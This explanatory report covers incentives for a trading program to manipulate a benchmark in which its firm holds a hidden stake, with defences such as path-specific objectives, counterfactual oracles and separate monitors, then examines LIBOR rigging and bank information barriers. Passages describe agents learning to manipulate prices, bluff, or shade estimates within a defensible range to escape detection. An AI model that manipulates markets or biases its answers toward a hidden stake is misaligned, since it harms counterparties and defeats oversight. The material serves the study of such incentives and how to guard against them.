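"Admits" means only that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. When the hidden stake is balanced, the expected stake is zero, so changing the second copy of the order has no effect on the average reward and there is no incentive. The diagram is nevertheless the same as for a firm that is long 75 percent of the time. Hiding a balanced stake is therefore safe because the stake averages zero. If the firm's position starts to lean one way and training continues, the incentive returns even if no one changes the program or its inputs.

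The diagrams also bear on whether the program intends to move the benchmark. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) builds on an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if some option it rejected would have done at least as well had the effect been guaranteed. With a stake of +40, if the benchmark were certain to rise by 0.4 anyway, ordering nothing would earn 16 instead of 8, so the program intends the rise. A program with a hidden stake that is long 75 percent of the time also meets the definition, since ordering nothing would earn 4 instead of 2. However, the definition relies on the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. It is unclear what those are for a program that has only been adjusted towards buying and may not represent a benchmark at all.

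The path test applies to one agent making one decision, and it can mislead when training involves two networks. Everitt, Fox and colleagues discuss this problem in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, for methods like the one Tsaknaki and colleagues used. The network that chooses actions fails the formal test because its own goal is just a good score from the other network, yet it behaves as if it were trying to control its environment. A firm should therefore not feel safe just because the network placing the orders never receives the reward directly.

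### Cutting the path through the benchmark

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing what the agent maximises to a *path-specific objective*, which rewards it only for effects that do not pass through *delicate* parts of the environment. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and deliberate action can easily damage it. One example is the market price of an asset, since deliberately influencing it may be illegal. To calculate the objective, the designer replaces the delicate variable's actual value with the value it would have had under some default action.

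For the trader, the delicate variable is the benchmark and the natural default is to order nothing:

path-specific reward = −a²/2 + s × the change in the benchmark if the program had ordered nothing

The second term no longer depends on the order, so the best order is zero. This holds whether or not the program sees the stake, and however much the firm's position leans one way.

In this small model, taking the contracts out of the reward gives the same result as using the path-specific reward. The two methods differ when the program has some legitimate use for the contracts. For example, if it also decides whether to sell them to another bank at a quoted price, it has no reason to decide well when its reward leaves them out. The path-specific reward gives it a reason, because it values the contracts at the level the benchmark would have reached without the program's own trades.

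Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed in the reward calculation takes the long route, but if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short one. A trader with a path-specific reward could similarly respond to a move in the benchmark that other people had caused.

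Their second experiment is closer to the problem of selection. It uses Krueger and colleagues' population-based training on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decided which recommenders survived, calculating it as if recommendations had not changed users' preferences. Preferences drifted less than under the ordinary score, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. If a firm selected among its five trading programs in the same way, valuing its contracts at a benchmark that leaves out each program's own effect, it would choose the version that orders nothing.

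### Difficulties with path-specific objectives

Someone has to estimate what the benchmark would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the market under a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how the benchmark normally changes, or freezing it at its current value. Freezing it is the easiest option, and for a trader it might mean valuing the contracts at the opening price. The estimate must not depend on the action the program is choosing, or the program will again have an incentive to manipulate the benchmark.

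When a program makes a series of decisions, experiments cannot separate the effects that should count from those that should not. A large purchase in the morning uses up the cheap sell orders in the market. This makes the program's afternoon purchases more expensive, which should count against the program, but it also raises the day's average price, which should not count. Separating the two effects requires observing the same afternoon with and without the morning purchase. A simulator can do this by rerunning the day with the same random events, so the method is much more practical for programs trained in simulation.

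The problem is well known in statistics, where a variable on both a counted path and an uncounted one is called a *recanting witness*. *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses* (2025) explains why it is common in economic data. After an oil-price shock, consumer prices and interest rates both move, then affect each other as well as industrial production. Isolating one path requires assuming that no such variables exist, and even a randomised experiment cannot test that assumption. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four ways to estimate the effect along a chosen path despite a recanting witness, using proxies for unmeasured causes. Its treatment is either given or not, whereas a trading program can choose an order of any size at any moment.

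Removing the incentive also does not guarantee that the benchmark is safe. A program that buys a large amount for a client will push up the average as a side effect, and a path-specific reward does not discourage this. In the recommender experiment, even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat. Carey considers it an open question when a delicate variable can withstand such unintended influence. An alternative is to penalise the agent for any change it causes, but *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) warns that this gives the agent a reason to hold the variable in place. A trader with such a penalty might sell to stop the benchmark from rising, even when there are good reasons for the rise.

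*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player who was usually strong but occasionally weak could bluff to avoid an attack. With the path through the opponent's decision removed, the player learned to be honest. In the second, a player saw a number and reported it to someone who had to bet on it. The player earned nothing except through that bet, so removing the path left it with nothing to learn. *Shielding*, which tests each candidate strategy for deception and keeps the best one that passes, produced honest reports in both games. But it needs a safe strategy to start from, and it has to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. An AI financial adviser resembles the player in the second game, because its advice is useful only if it affects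 what the client does.

Another way to cut the path is to separate the occasions when the agent acts from those when it earns a reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss this for a system that answers questions about future stock prices. If people trade on its answers, it can make a prediction come true by announcing it. In a scheme called the *counterfactual oracle*, a coin toss decides whether people read the answer or it stays sealed. The system is rewarded for accuracy only when the answer stays sealed and always gets zero otherwise, so it can influence the price only when it gains nothing from doing so.

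Training a trading program on recorded prices has a similar effect. The program's orders cannot change a recorded benchmark, so it cannot learn to manipulate one, even if its reward includes the contracts. But it also cannot learn how much its orders will move the market, which is a large part of trading well.

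## LIBOR: rate submitters and the derivatives desks

For decades, a few employees at each of several large banks submitted a daily estimate of what it would cost their bank to borrow. An average of these estimates became LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. It determined the payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, many of them held by the banks themselves. Like the trading program with 40 contracts, a submitter was therefore an agent whose ordinary task moved a benchmark on which the principal had an outside stake. But while the program has to lose money on its trades to move the average, a submitter only had to enter a different number.

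### How the rate was calculated

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, asked each bank on a panel at what rate it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. The answer was a judgement and didn't have to match any actual loan, but it was supposed to concern only borrowing. The US dollar panel had sixteen banks, and the rate was the average of the eight answers left after discarding the four highest and the four lowest.

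The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million over its LIBOR submissions. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) records that on Friday 10 March 2006, two traders in derivatives (contracts whose payout depends on a price or rate) asked for a low three-month dollar submission on the following Monday. One said his desk had about 80 billion due to reset that Monday. When Monday came, the submitter wrote that he was going for 4.90 percent, "altho 91 is what I should be posting".

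The difference is one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point. On $80 billion over three months, one basis point is worth $2 million. If Barclays' answer was among the eight that counted, lowering it by one basis point lowered LIBOR by an eighth of a basis point, worth $250,000 to the desk, assuming the whole $80 billion gained from a lower rate.

Discarding the extreme answers limits this kind of gain but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a bank whose honest answer would have counted toward the average submits a very low one instead. Its answer is discarded, and the fourth-lowest answer among the other fifteen banks, which would otherwise have been discarded, now counts. LIBOR falls by an eighth of the difference between that answer and the bank's honest one. Barclays traders knew this and sometimes asked for a submission low enough to be "kicked out". Going below the fourth-lowest answer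 doesn't lower LIBOR any further, and it looks more suspicious.

### How submitters learned what the traders wanted

At Barclays, derivatives traders told the submitters which rates they wanted. The FSA counted at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009, 58 about EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, and 26 about yen LIBOR. One trader set calendar reminders to ask. Before sending a request, at least one would shout across the desk to check that no colleague wanted the opposite. A typical request gave only a direction and a maturity, such as a high one-month rate and a low three-month rate, but that was all a submitter needed to know about the bank's contracts.

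The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 percent were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. Some submissions would have been consistent without a request, so the 70 percent figure doesn't measure how many the requests changed. One submitter said he moved his figure by a basis point or two to comply, though he thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rate he gave. Another thought he could justify the submissions from market data, and a third denied taking the requests into account.

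The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) made it even easier for traders to ask submitters for rates. In October 2006, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) on RBS, the bank seated its derivatives traders with the money market traders, who managed its cash and submitted its rates. Managers wanted the two groups to share information about markets and set no limits on what they could say about LIBOR. Submitters sometimes asked for instructions themselves, as when one wrote "CHF LIBORs, anything special" to a Swiss franc derivatives trader.

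When a yen submitter was on holiday, a derivatives trader filled in. A colleague once told one of these substitutes that he expected the rate to fall by only one basis point. The substitute replied that it would not if he had anything to do with it, and added that he did have something to do with it. Restricting messages between desks does not help when the trader who holds the contracts also submits the rate.

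Even the regular submitters had a stake in LIBOR. They traded in the money market, where many loans were priced off LIBOR, and their bonuses depended partly on their trading profits. One acknowledged internally that he set a rate to benefit his interest as a money market trader. Hiding all of the bank's derivatives positions from him would not have removed this incentive, and RBS could hardly hide his own loans from him, because managing the bank's borrowing qualified him to estimate its cost.

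Barclays also had a reason unrelated to its contracts to submit low rates. Each bank's submission was public, and during the financial crisis a high one suggested that the bank was struggling to borrow. On 29 November 2007 a Barclays submitter wanted to submit 5.50 percent for one-month dollars, but managers overruled him on a conference call because they expected bad press, and Barclays submitted 5.30. An information barrier between desks would have made no difference, because everyone on the panel knew that their bank gained from looking healthy, and the Barclays submitter was acting on an instruction.

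### Two chances to build a barrier

In September 2007 a senior Barclays manager warned that submitters should not know the derivatives traders' positions. The compliance department agreed to draft a policy, but then decided that there was no risk of submitters learning the firm's overall exposure to LIBOR and that no information barrier was needed. This overlooked the fact that a submitter could skew a submission to help one desk without knowing the bank's total position. Traders' requests continued that same month. The FSA found no refusal of a euro trader's request until May 2009, when a submitter wrote that compliance "would have a real issue with that".

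RBS moved its desks apart again in a reorganisation that began in late 2008, but one submitter stayed among the derivatives traders until April 2009. The bank did this for business reasons and still put no limits on communication. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*, the US regulator's case against RBS, concludes that the new seating "did nothing to slow the scheme". Traders sent their requests by chat message instead. The FSA found a sharp rise in written requests after the move, but nobody had recorded the spoken ones, so it is unknown whether the total rose or fell.

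A written rule didn't stop the requests either. In 2008 the British Bankers' Association required the staff who managed a bank's cash, not its derivatives, to submit the rates. It also drafted a procedure under which submitters could not rely on information from outside the cash area. Requests at RBS continued until November 2010. By then the staff knew investigators were interested. One submitter turned down a trader's request in a chat, then telephoned the trader to explain that they could no longer have such conversations there. He added, "Leave it with me", and said it wouldn't be a problem.

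This doesn't show that a real barrier would have failed, because RBS changed the distance between people but left every channel of communication open, and Barclays never built a barrier. LIBOR was in one respect a promising case for hiding the stake, because hiding works best when the stake changes direction unpredictably, and the derivatives traders' wishes could reverse overnight. One RBS trader asked for very low Swiss franc rates and added, "from tomorrow, we need them thru the roof", a reversal that a submitter could not have guessed without hearing from him.

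### What the submissions themselves show

Messages reveal only the manipulation that people wrote down. Economists have looked for the rest in the published submissions. Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, presents a test from his work with Connan Snider. It starts from a simple model of what a bank gains by misreporting:

payoff = v × LIBOR − (δ/2) × (submission − true borrowing cost)²

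Here v is the bank's stake in the rate, and δ (delta) sets how fast the expected cost of detection grows as the submission departs from the truth. Since a submission that counts has a weight of one eighth, the best one is

submission = true borrowing cost + (v/8δ) × probability that the submission counts

This has the same form as the worked model of the trader, except for the last term. A bank that wants a lower rate has no reason to go below the other banks' fourth-lowest submission, so its submissions should cluster there, whereas a bank that only wants to look healthy cares about its own published figure and has no particular reason to stop there.

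Youle used three-month dollar submissions from January 2005 to early 2011. Banks' submissions were often close together for innocent reasons, so he used a statistical model of how the sixteen banks' submissions usually moved together to estimate how much bunching to expect. In almost every period, there was significantly more bunching than the model predicted. The main exception was the last period, from October 2009, when one version of the test found almost no difference. Simulations suggested that the test could miss mild manipulation. When manipulation moved submissions an average of 0.22 basis points away from honest ones, the test detected a manipulating bank only 50 to 60 percent of the time in samples of 150 to 250 days.

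This is good evidence that banks were aiming at the average, but not direct evidence about their contracts, which Youle did not observe. Banks don't publish their exposure to LIBOR, so Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, estimated it from share prices. If a bank's shares tended to rise when LIBOR rose, they inferred that the bank gained from a higher rate. They made this estimate over rolling 26-week periods for each of the main currencies and maturities, then tested whether it predicted the bank's average submission over the following month. They controlled for the bank's credit risk, among other things, because an honest submission should be higher for a riskier bank.

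Between 2001 and 2012, banks that stood to gain from a higher LIBOR submitted higher rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a submission 0.07 basis points higher. That is tiny, but Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it could gain or lose up to €68 million for each basis point. The association was almost three times as strong for three-month dollar LIBOR as for the other rates, and that rate had by far the most contracts tied to it. The estimated exposures changed sign within three months in 56 percent of cases. Noise in the estimates would produce some of those reversals, but balance-sheet data for a few banks showed a similar 43 percent.

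The researchers then split the data at the end of 2010, when the investigations were becoming serious. The link between exposure and submissions was clear before that date and close to zero afterwards. In the earlier period, the link was also much stronger at the five banks that later paid the largest fines than at the others, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the threat of penalties can deter manipulation even without a change in how a benchmark works.

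### The rules that followed

Submitting rates to LIBOR was not a regulated activity in the UK during the manipulation. The FSA later cited this gap to explain why it had handled the early warnings too narrowly. In 2012, the government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review the system. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, published principles for benchmarks in 2013. The EU's Benchmarks Regulation followed in 2016 and has applied since 2018.

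| | Information | Pay | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley Review | A code of conduct covering banks' internal controls | No separate recommendation | Regulate submission, with approved individuals, records and outside audits |
| IOSCO principles | Separate staff and reporting lines where appropriate; no submissions from trading or sales staff without adequate checks | Pay policies that address incentives to manipulate | Senior review and sign-off, training, reports of suspicious submissions |
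| EU Benchmarks Regulation, for interest rates | Submitters physically apart from interest rate derivatives traders; controls on exchanging information | No direct link to the pay or revenue of staff whose work creates a conflict | Sign-off, audits, records of communications and of the bank's exposure |

The EU rules come closest to hiding the stake from the submitter, and they add two other safeguards. The rule on pay keeps the derivatives desk's profits out of the submitter's reward, in case the submitter learns about them anyway. The record of the bank's exposure lets an auditor check whether submissions followed the stake. A firm could treat a trading program the same way by keeping the firm's contracts out of the program's observation and reward, and having a separate monitor compare those contracts with the program's orders.

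The reforms dealt differently with the crisis-era motive, which was to make the bank look healthy. Wheatley recommended waiting three months before publishing individual submissions, so that a low figure could no longer reassure anyone on the day it was submitted. The delay removes that motive without hiding anything from the submitter. Youle warns that concealing submissions could encourage manipulation to profit from LIBOR-linked contracts, because outsiders would find such manipulation harder to detect.

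### Did separating submitters from traders work?

There is no good estimate of what separation achieved on its own. Gandhi and colleagues ended their data in 2012 so that the official reforms of 2013 would not affect the result, but some banks had already changed their own controls. In June 2010 Barclays restricted advance discussion of submissions to the people who set them and their managers. RBS introduced controls against derivatives traders' influence in June 2011, and in March 2012 it separated the jobs of submitter and money market trader. The link between exposure and submissions could have disappeared because employees feared punishment, because they stopped hearing what the traders wanted, or both. Investigations probably prompted many of these controls, in which case enforcement may have worked partly through separation.

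The banks that escaped the largest fines showed no significant manipulation before 2011, so finding none afterwards reveals little about what deterred them. Fines also didn't correct everything at once. In a later case, the *Final Notice* from the FCA, the FSA's successor, describes RBS's failures to protect information about clients' orders while the bank was already on notice about LIBOR.

From 2013 the changes overlapped even more. A new administrator took over LIBOR, the rate was discontinued for less-used currencies and maturities, and the UK made it a specific crime to give false or misleading information for a benchmark. By 2019 banks had moved to a method that used actual transactions where possible and judgement only as a last resort. The last panel, for the dollar, closed in June 2023. A cleaner test would compare banks that separated submitters from derivatives traders at different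 times while facing the same regulator and the same formula. The studies above do not do this, and there may not have been enough banks for a convincing result.

### The Supreme Court and the meaning of an honest rate

In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader whose sentence had been set at eleven years on appeal, and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. Juries had convicted them of conspiracy to defraud, Hayes over yen LIBOR and Palombo over EURIBOR. The trial judges had told the juries that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be a genuine answer to the benchmark question. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong, because whether a submitter genuinely believed the figure was a question of fact for the jury.

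Under the Court's ruling, a submission still had to express a genuine opinion. The Court did not find that the traders were honest, and it said there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes. The Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted the two men, chose not to seek a retrial. The ruling left the regulators' settlements with the banks in place and did not concern the newer offence of misleading a benchmark.

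The ruling makes it more attractive to keep submitters from learning what the derivatives desk wants. A bank could plausibly borrow at either 4.90 or 4.91 percent, and the Barclays submitter who shaded his figures thought they were still achievable. If a submitter knows that the desk wants 4.90 and chooses it, a prosecutor has to prove what he believed, whereas the desk's wishes cannot influence a submitter who has no way of finding them out. The same holds for a language model that gives an estimate within a defensible range, since checking the answer alone would rarely expose a small bias.

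### Making the rate harder to move

A benchmark's formula can also protect it from manipulation, regardless of what anyone knows about the contracts. Duffie and Dworczak, whose work guided the choice of benchmark in the Michigan simulation, analysed this problem in *Robust Benchmark Design*. In their model, an administrator estimates a market price from transactions, but some traders have outside stakes in the estimate and may trade to move it. The administrator chooses how much weight each transaction gets, balancing random error against manipulation. If traders can split a large order into small ones undetected, giving small trades extra weight encourages them to split their orders. Duffie and Dworczak proved that the volume-weighted average price is the best unbiased weighted average in that case.

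In the worked model, halving how far an order moves the benchmark would cut the gain from manipulation by three quarters. Unlike hiding the stake, this works even when the stake never changes.

Basing a rate on transactions also makes manipulation cost money, since moving the rate takes real trades. But a benchmark based on only a few trades still isn't robust. Verstein (2015), in *Benchmark Manipulation*, argues that benchmarks are easier to move than markets because they usually reflect a small slice of trading. His example is a currency benchmark drawn from two minutes of trades on a single venue. Barclays traders had already tried something similar with EURIBOR. In early 2007 one of them planned for weeks to "push the cash downwards" on a day when many futures contracts settled, hoping that lower money-market rates would lead other banks to submit lower figures.

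LIBOR could not be rescued in this way because it had too few transactions. During the crisis, banks in London almost stopped lending to each other for longer than overnight, so there would often have been almost no three-month loans to average. The main replacement in the United States, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans backed by US government bonds, a market of more than a trillion dollars a day. One bank would find it very hard to shift that median, but it doesn't measure what banks pay to borrow from each other for three months without collateral. Anyone who needs that figure still has to ask someone for a judgement, so what that person knows and how they are paid still matter.

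## Information barriers inside banks

Barclays decided that its LIBOR submitters did not need an information barrier. Such barriers are routine elsewhere in large banks, mostly between staff who lend to or advise companies and staff who trade shares. A loan officer may learn that a borrower is about to receive a takeover bid, which would raise its share price. That is *material non-public information*, confidential information that would matter to an investor's decision. If the bank's traders heard about the bid, they could buy shares before it was announced, at the expense of whoever sold to them, which is illegal in most countries.

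Banks have tried for decades to keep information from their traders in this way, and there is a long record of the traders' orders. Economists cannot observe what a trader heard, but they can check whether a bank's traders do better in the shares of its borrowers than in other shares.

### How a barrier works

Compliance staff divide the bank into a private side, where people regularly handle clients' secrets, and a public side, where people trade, sell or publish research. The two sides report to different managers and work in separate areas that open only to certain key cards. Computer systems limit each deal's files to the people working on it.

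Suppose a company asks the bank to finance its purchase of a rival. The bankers notify the *control room*, the compliance staff who keep track of such secrets, and the control room puts both companies on a *watch list*. Very few people can see this list. Traders keep trading as usual while the control room checks their orders in the two companies' shares for anything odd. Later it may move the companies to a *restricted list*, which traders can see, and which bans or limits trading in those shares.

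When the bankers need help from the public side, for instance from an analyst who knows the rival's industry, the analyst goes through an approved *wall-crossing*. According to CertFuel's *Information Barriers and Watch / Restricted Lists*, training material for US securities exams, the analyst signs an acknowledgment, the firm logs the crossing against a named deal, and a flag on the analyst's account restricts trading during the crossing and afterwards. Sacks and Blau (2024), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, count written policies, crossing procedures, and watch and restricted lists among the minimum elements of an effective barrier.

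A few people, including senior managers, lawyers and compliance staff, are permanently *above the wall*, meaning they see information from both sides. An executive who runs both lending and trading can hardly avoid knowing about both, so the bank has to rely on that executive's discretion.

The lists matter because they still work after a secret has leaked. A trader who hears about the bid over lunch cannot buy a restricted share, at least not through the bank. In *The Chinese Wall*, Lipton and Mazur defended combining a barrier with these lists against Leonard Chazen, who thought a barrier was enough by itself. They doubted that courts would accept a barrier without such reinforcement as a defence to a securities fraud charge. In practice, banks add a trading ban for the cases where hiding information is most likely to fail.

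### What the law asks for

In the United States, section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires every registered broker or dealer to write down reasonable rules against misusing material non-public information, keep them up to date and enforce them. What counts as reasonable depends on the nature of the firm's business. The section does not stop a firm from trading its clients' shares. A firm with careless procedures can violate it even if no trader profits, and a leak does not necessarily mean that the firm has violated it.

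Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026) explain in *Know Your Customer* that EU law lets a bank trade a company's shares while its loan officers hold inside information about that company, provided effective internal arrangements keep the information from the traders. Without this barrier, the bank would have to stop trading the shares whenever any part of it learned inside information about the company.

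After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States went further and banned banks with insured deposits from *proprietary trading*, or trading for their own profit. The ban exempts *market making*, in which a dealer stands ready to buy and sell so that customers can trade. An expert group proposed a similar ban for the EU, but the member states could not agree on it. Germany passed a milder law that requires banks with very large trading operations to move those operations to a separate subsidiary. The law also requires risk management to remain central, so someone still has to look at the loans and the trades together.

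### What US examiners found

In September 2012 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, reported on how brokerage firms handled confidential information. Examiners had visited 19 firms, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Commission examined six of the largest, and the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, examined the other 13.

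The main concern in the SEC (2012) summary was the significant amount of informal, undocumented conversation between people who held secrets and people who could profit from those secrets. Firms considered these contacts too numerous to record, so they told employees to report any problem themselves. At some firms, a senior executive received secrets from one unit while managing another that could trade on them, with few if any restrictions.

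Many of the other gaps were mundane. According to Proskauer, some private areas had glass walls, so passers-by could read what was inside. Computer support and operations staff often worked with the private side but had no physical barrier around them. Some firms checked who sent and received emails but did not read them, and some did not monitor internal chat rooms. Others put a deal on the watch list only after the client signed a formal mandate, although the bankers already knew about it. After an approved wall-crossing, some firms never reviewed the newly informed traders' later trades.

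The better firms logged who opened confidential files and compared access rights with the list of people who needed them. A failure of this second control at the trading firm Virtu led to a later case. The better firms also looked for patterns, such as an account that traded in several watch-list companies or bought a share it had never held before. Some extended these checks to options, loans and credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults), because a trader can profit from a secret about a company without trading its shares.

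The examiners inspected controls, which don't show how much information gets through. A glass wall between departments may do no harm for years, and two old friends may talk even at a firm with perfect records. Measuring the leaks requires looking at the trades.

### Evidence from funds and other lenders

In *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, Massa and Rehman (2008) studied mutual funds that belonged to the same financial group as a bank. After the bank made a loan, these funds bought far more of the borrower's stock than unrelated funds did. These holdings outperformed the funds' other stocks in the same industry by up to 1.6 percent a month. The pattern appeared mostly in funds near the lending bank and in small, young, poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman concluded that the information travelled through informal channels such as personal acquaintances.

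Proximity is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for acquaintance, because a fund manager who works near the bank may also work near the borrower and know the company from local sources. It would help to know who received the confidential information and exactly when.

Loan renegotiations come close to providing that. A company that borrows from a group of lenders usually needs all of them to agree before it can change the interest rate, so it explains its finances to them on a private conference call. Many of these lenders are now mutual funds, hedge funds and insurers that also trade shares. In a draft of *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, Ivashina and Sun (2007) examined 110 renegotiations between 1998 and 2005. On average, the public learned about a change to the loan 39 days after the lenders agreed to it.

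Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, compared the trades of investors who had been on the call with other investors' trades in the same stock and with their own trades in other stocks. The published version reports that the informed investors outperformed by about 5.4 percent a year. The draft put the figure at 8.8 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

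The weak point is timing, because the investors' stock holdings were visible only at the end of each quarter. In the draft, Ivashina and Sun assume that the investors traded immediately after the renegotiation. They partly addressed this problem by checking the cases in which the news stayed private until the following quarter, and found similar results. But the borrowers' share prices did not move significantly either on the day of the renegotiation or when it became public. Ivashina and Sun suggest that good and bad news were mixed together. That may be right, but it makes it harder to tell what private information the investors were profiting from.

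These investors also had weaker barriers than a bank would. The draft describes their "ethical walls" as paper procedures, a softer version of the physical and functional separation inside banks. The study is therefore better evidence about written rules than about that kind of separation.

Analysts' forecasts, like trades, can show whether information crosses a bank's internal barriers. If a bank's analysts learn what its loan officers know, their profit forecasts for borrowers should become more accurate. *Do Bank Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending* reports this effect, particularly for borrowers with more undisclosed bad news. The analysts had an advantage only when their bank was the loan's lead arranger, not when it only contributed money. General skill at judging borrowers would not explain this difference, because it would have given them an advantage in both cases.

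### German banks trading their borrowers' shares

Haselmann and colleagues had much better data than earlier researchers. Banks in Germany had to report every trade to one supervisor and every large loan to another, and Haselmann's team was the first to combine the two sets of records. Their data covered 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017. They examined about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings, dividend changes and takeovers. They counted a bank as a company's *relationship bank* if it was the largest lender or had made at least a quarter of the company's loans.

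For each event, they measured each bank's net share purchases in the two weeks beforehand. They compared relationship banks with other banks trading before the same event. They also compared each bank's trades in borrowers' shares with its trades in other companies from the same industry. If secrets leak, relationship banks should buy more before good news than before bad news. The table gives this difference in basis points of the company's shares.

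| Events | Extra buying before good news, relative to bad news |
|---|---|
| All events | 0.03 |
| Unscheduled earnings and dividend news | 0.20 |
| The same, where the share price moved less than 2% | 0.03, not distinguishable from zero |
| The same, where the share price moved more than 2% | 0.31 |

The amounts are small. For a company worth €2.2 billion, the sample average, 0.31 basis points is about €68,000 of stock, though the 0.31 figure is an average that includes banks that did not trade. The pattern of trading is stronger evidence than the amounts. These banks did best when the news surprised everyone else, whereas skilled traders should do best when it is easy to predict. The banks also reversed the purchases within about a month.

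Another way to measure the effect is to count how often a bank traded in the right direction before the news and then in the opposite direction afterwards. A bank trading at random would do this 25 percent of the time. For the larger surprises, banks without a lending relationship did so 25.8 percent of the time, so ordinary skill added very little. A lending relationship raised the probability by 6.2 percentage points.

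Several tests by Haselmann and colleagues suggest that banks trade their borrowers' shares well because of information they gain through lending, rather than because they lend to companies they already understand. The trading advantage existed only during the lending relationship, whereas a general understanding of the company should build up before the first loan and remain after the last repayment. For a given bank and borrower, the advantage was also three times larger in the quarter after a new loan, when the bank had just collected information.

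The most convincing test uses banks that lend to a company planning to take over another, but have never lent to the target. Their traders were about 20 percentage points more likely to make a well-timed trade and reversal when the target's news also involved the bank's borrower, and showed no such ability before the target's other news. If they were simply good at judging the target, they should have done well before all of its news, so the result is hard to explain without information from the borrower.

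A relationship was worth roughly €400,000 a quarter in extra trading profit. The estimate doubled but became less precise when the researchers compared the same bank and company with and without a relationship. The average relationship bank had relationships with 11 companies at a time. Banks made no profit on average on companies with which they had no relationship.

These findings do not identify who told whom. The data end in 2017, and the five largest banks account for 83 percent of the relationships, although leaving out any single bank does not change the results. The findings are still the strongest evidence that information gets through the barriers banks are legally required to maintain.

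### Studies that found little

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, used records of trades placed through individual brokers to look for investment bank clients who profited from the banks' confidential information. They tested connections through takeover advice, share offerings and loans, and found little evidence of such trading. They concluded that institutional investors are reluctant to use inside information in ways that can be traced.

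This conflicts less directly with the German result than it may seem to, because the two studies followed different trading. Griffin and colleagues mostly followed the banks' clients. For a client to profit, someone at the bank has to pass a secret outside the firm, and the client may place the order with a different broker. Haselmann and colleagues followed the banks' own trading, where the secret only has to reach a colleague and the profit stays in the firm. A bank's information barriers could therefore work well against leaks to clients but badly against leaks between departments.

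The choice of events also affects the results. In the German data, the effect was about six times as large for unscheduled earnings and dividend news as for all events together. Companies publish their regular results on known dates, and many traders prepare for them, so a study that concentrates on those dates can easily miss leakage. The choice of events is a less likely explanation for the conflicting findings on takeovers. Griffin and colleagues found little connected trading before takeovers, while Haselmann and colleagues found that relationship banks bought more before favourable takeover news, more likely because the two studies followed different traders.

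Infrequent data pushes results in the other direction. If a fund's holdings are visible only every three months, a purchase made the day after a public announcement looks the same as one made the day before. Griffin and colleagues argued that their more detailed records cast doubt on studies based on quarterly holdings. This criticism does not apply to the German records, which include the time of each trade.

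A correct guess can also look like a leak. Loan contracts often require a company to keep its debt below some multiple of its earnings. An investor who sees in the public accounts that a borrower is close to the limit may expect a renegotiation and sell, without having been told anything. Whether the investor guessed or was told decides whether the trade is illegal. The difference matters much less to a firm that wants to know whether hiding its contracts from a trading program works, because a program that guesses them correctly will move the benchmark just as far as one that reads them in a file.

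Traders who have inside information may also take care not to look suspicious. Almost all the insider trading cases that the German supervisor publicised in those years involved price moves of more than 10 percent. Relationship banks showed no unusual trading before news of that size, but before smaller surprises they built up their positions through many small trades. They switched to this style when a lending relationship began. Splitting an order also keeps it from moving the price, so the small trades don't prove concealment. But if traders avoid the cases that supervisors examine most closely, a bank that checks only large trades before large price moves will find that its barrier seems to work.

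### How the information gets through

Friendship and proximity best explain the mutual fund results, and they fit the examiners' worries about undocumented conversations. Key cards and file permissions don't stop two people from talking over lunch. RBS had the same problem after it moved its LIBOR submitters away from the derivatives traders, who sent messages instead.

A less obvious route across the barrier is through risk managers. They must know about both the bank's loans and its trading positions to limit its total losses, and EU banking rules require this. Suppose the trading desk has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and a loan officer learns that the company is about to announce excellent news. A risk manager who knows both facts can lower the desk's limit on that bet without revealing the news. The trader then buys shares to close the position just before the announcement.

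Haselmann and colleagues found trades that fit this account. Relationship banks that had been betting against a borrower's shares bought heavily before good news. Before bad news, relationship banks sold shares they already owned but did not start new bets on a fall. However, they also bought before good news when they already owned the shares, which a risk manager trying to limit losses would have had no reason to prompt. The researchers had no data on the limits, so they could not distinguish this route from a direct conversation.

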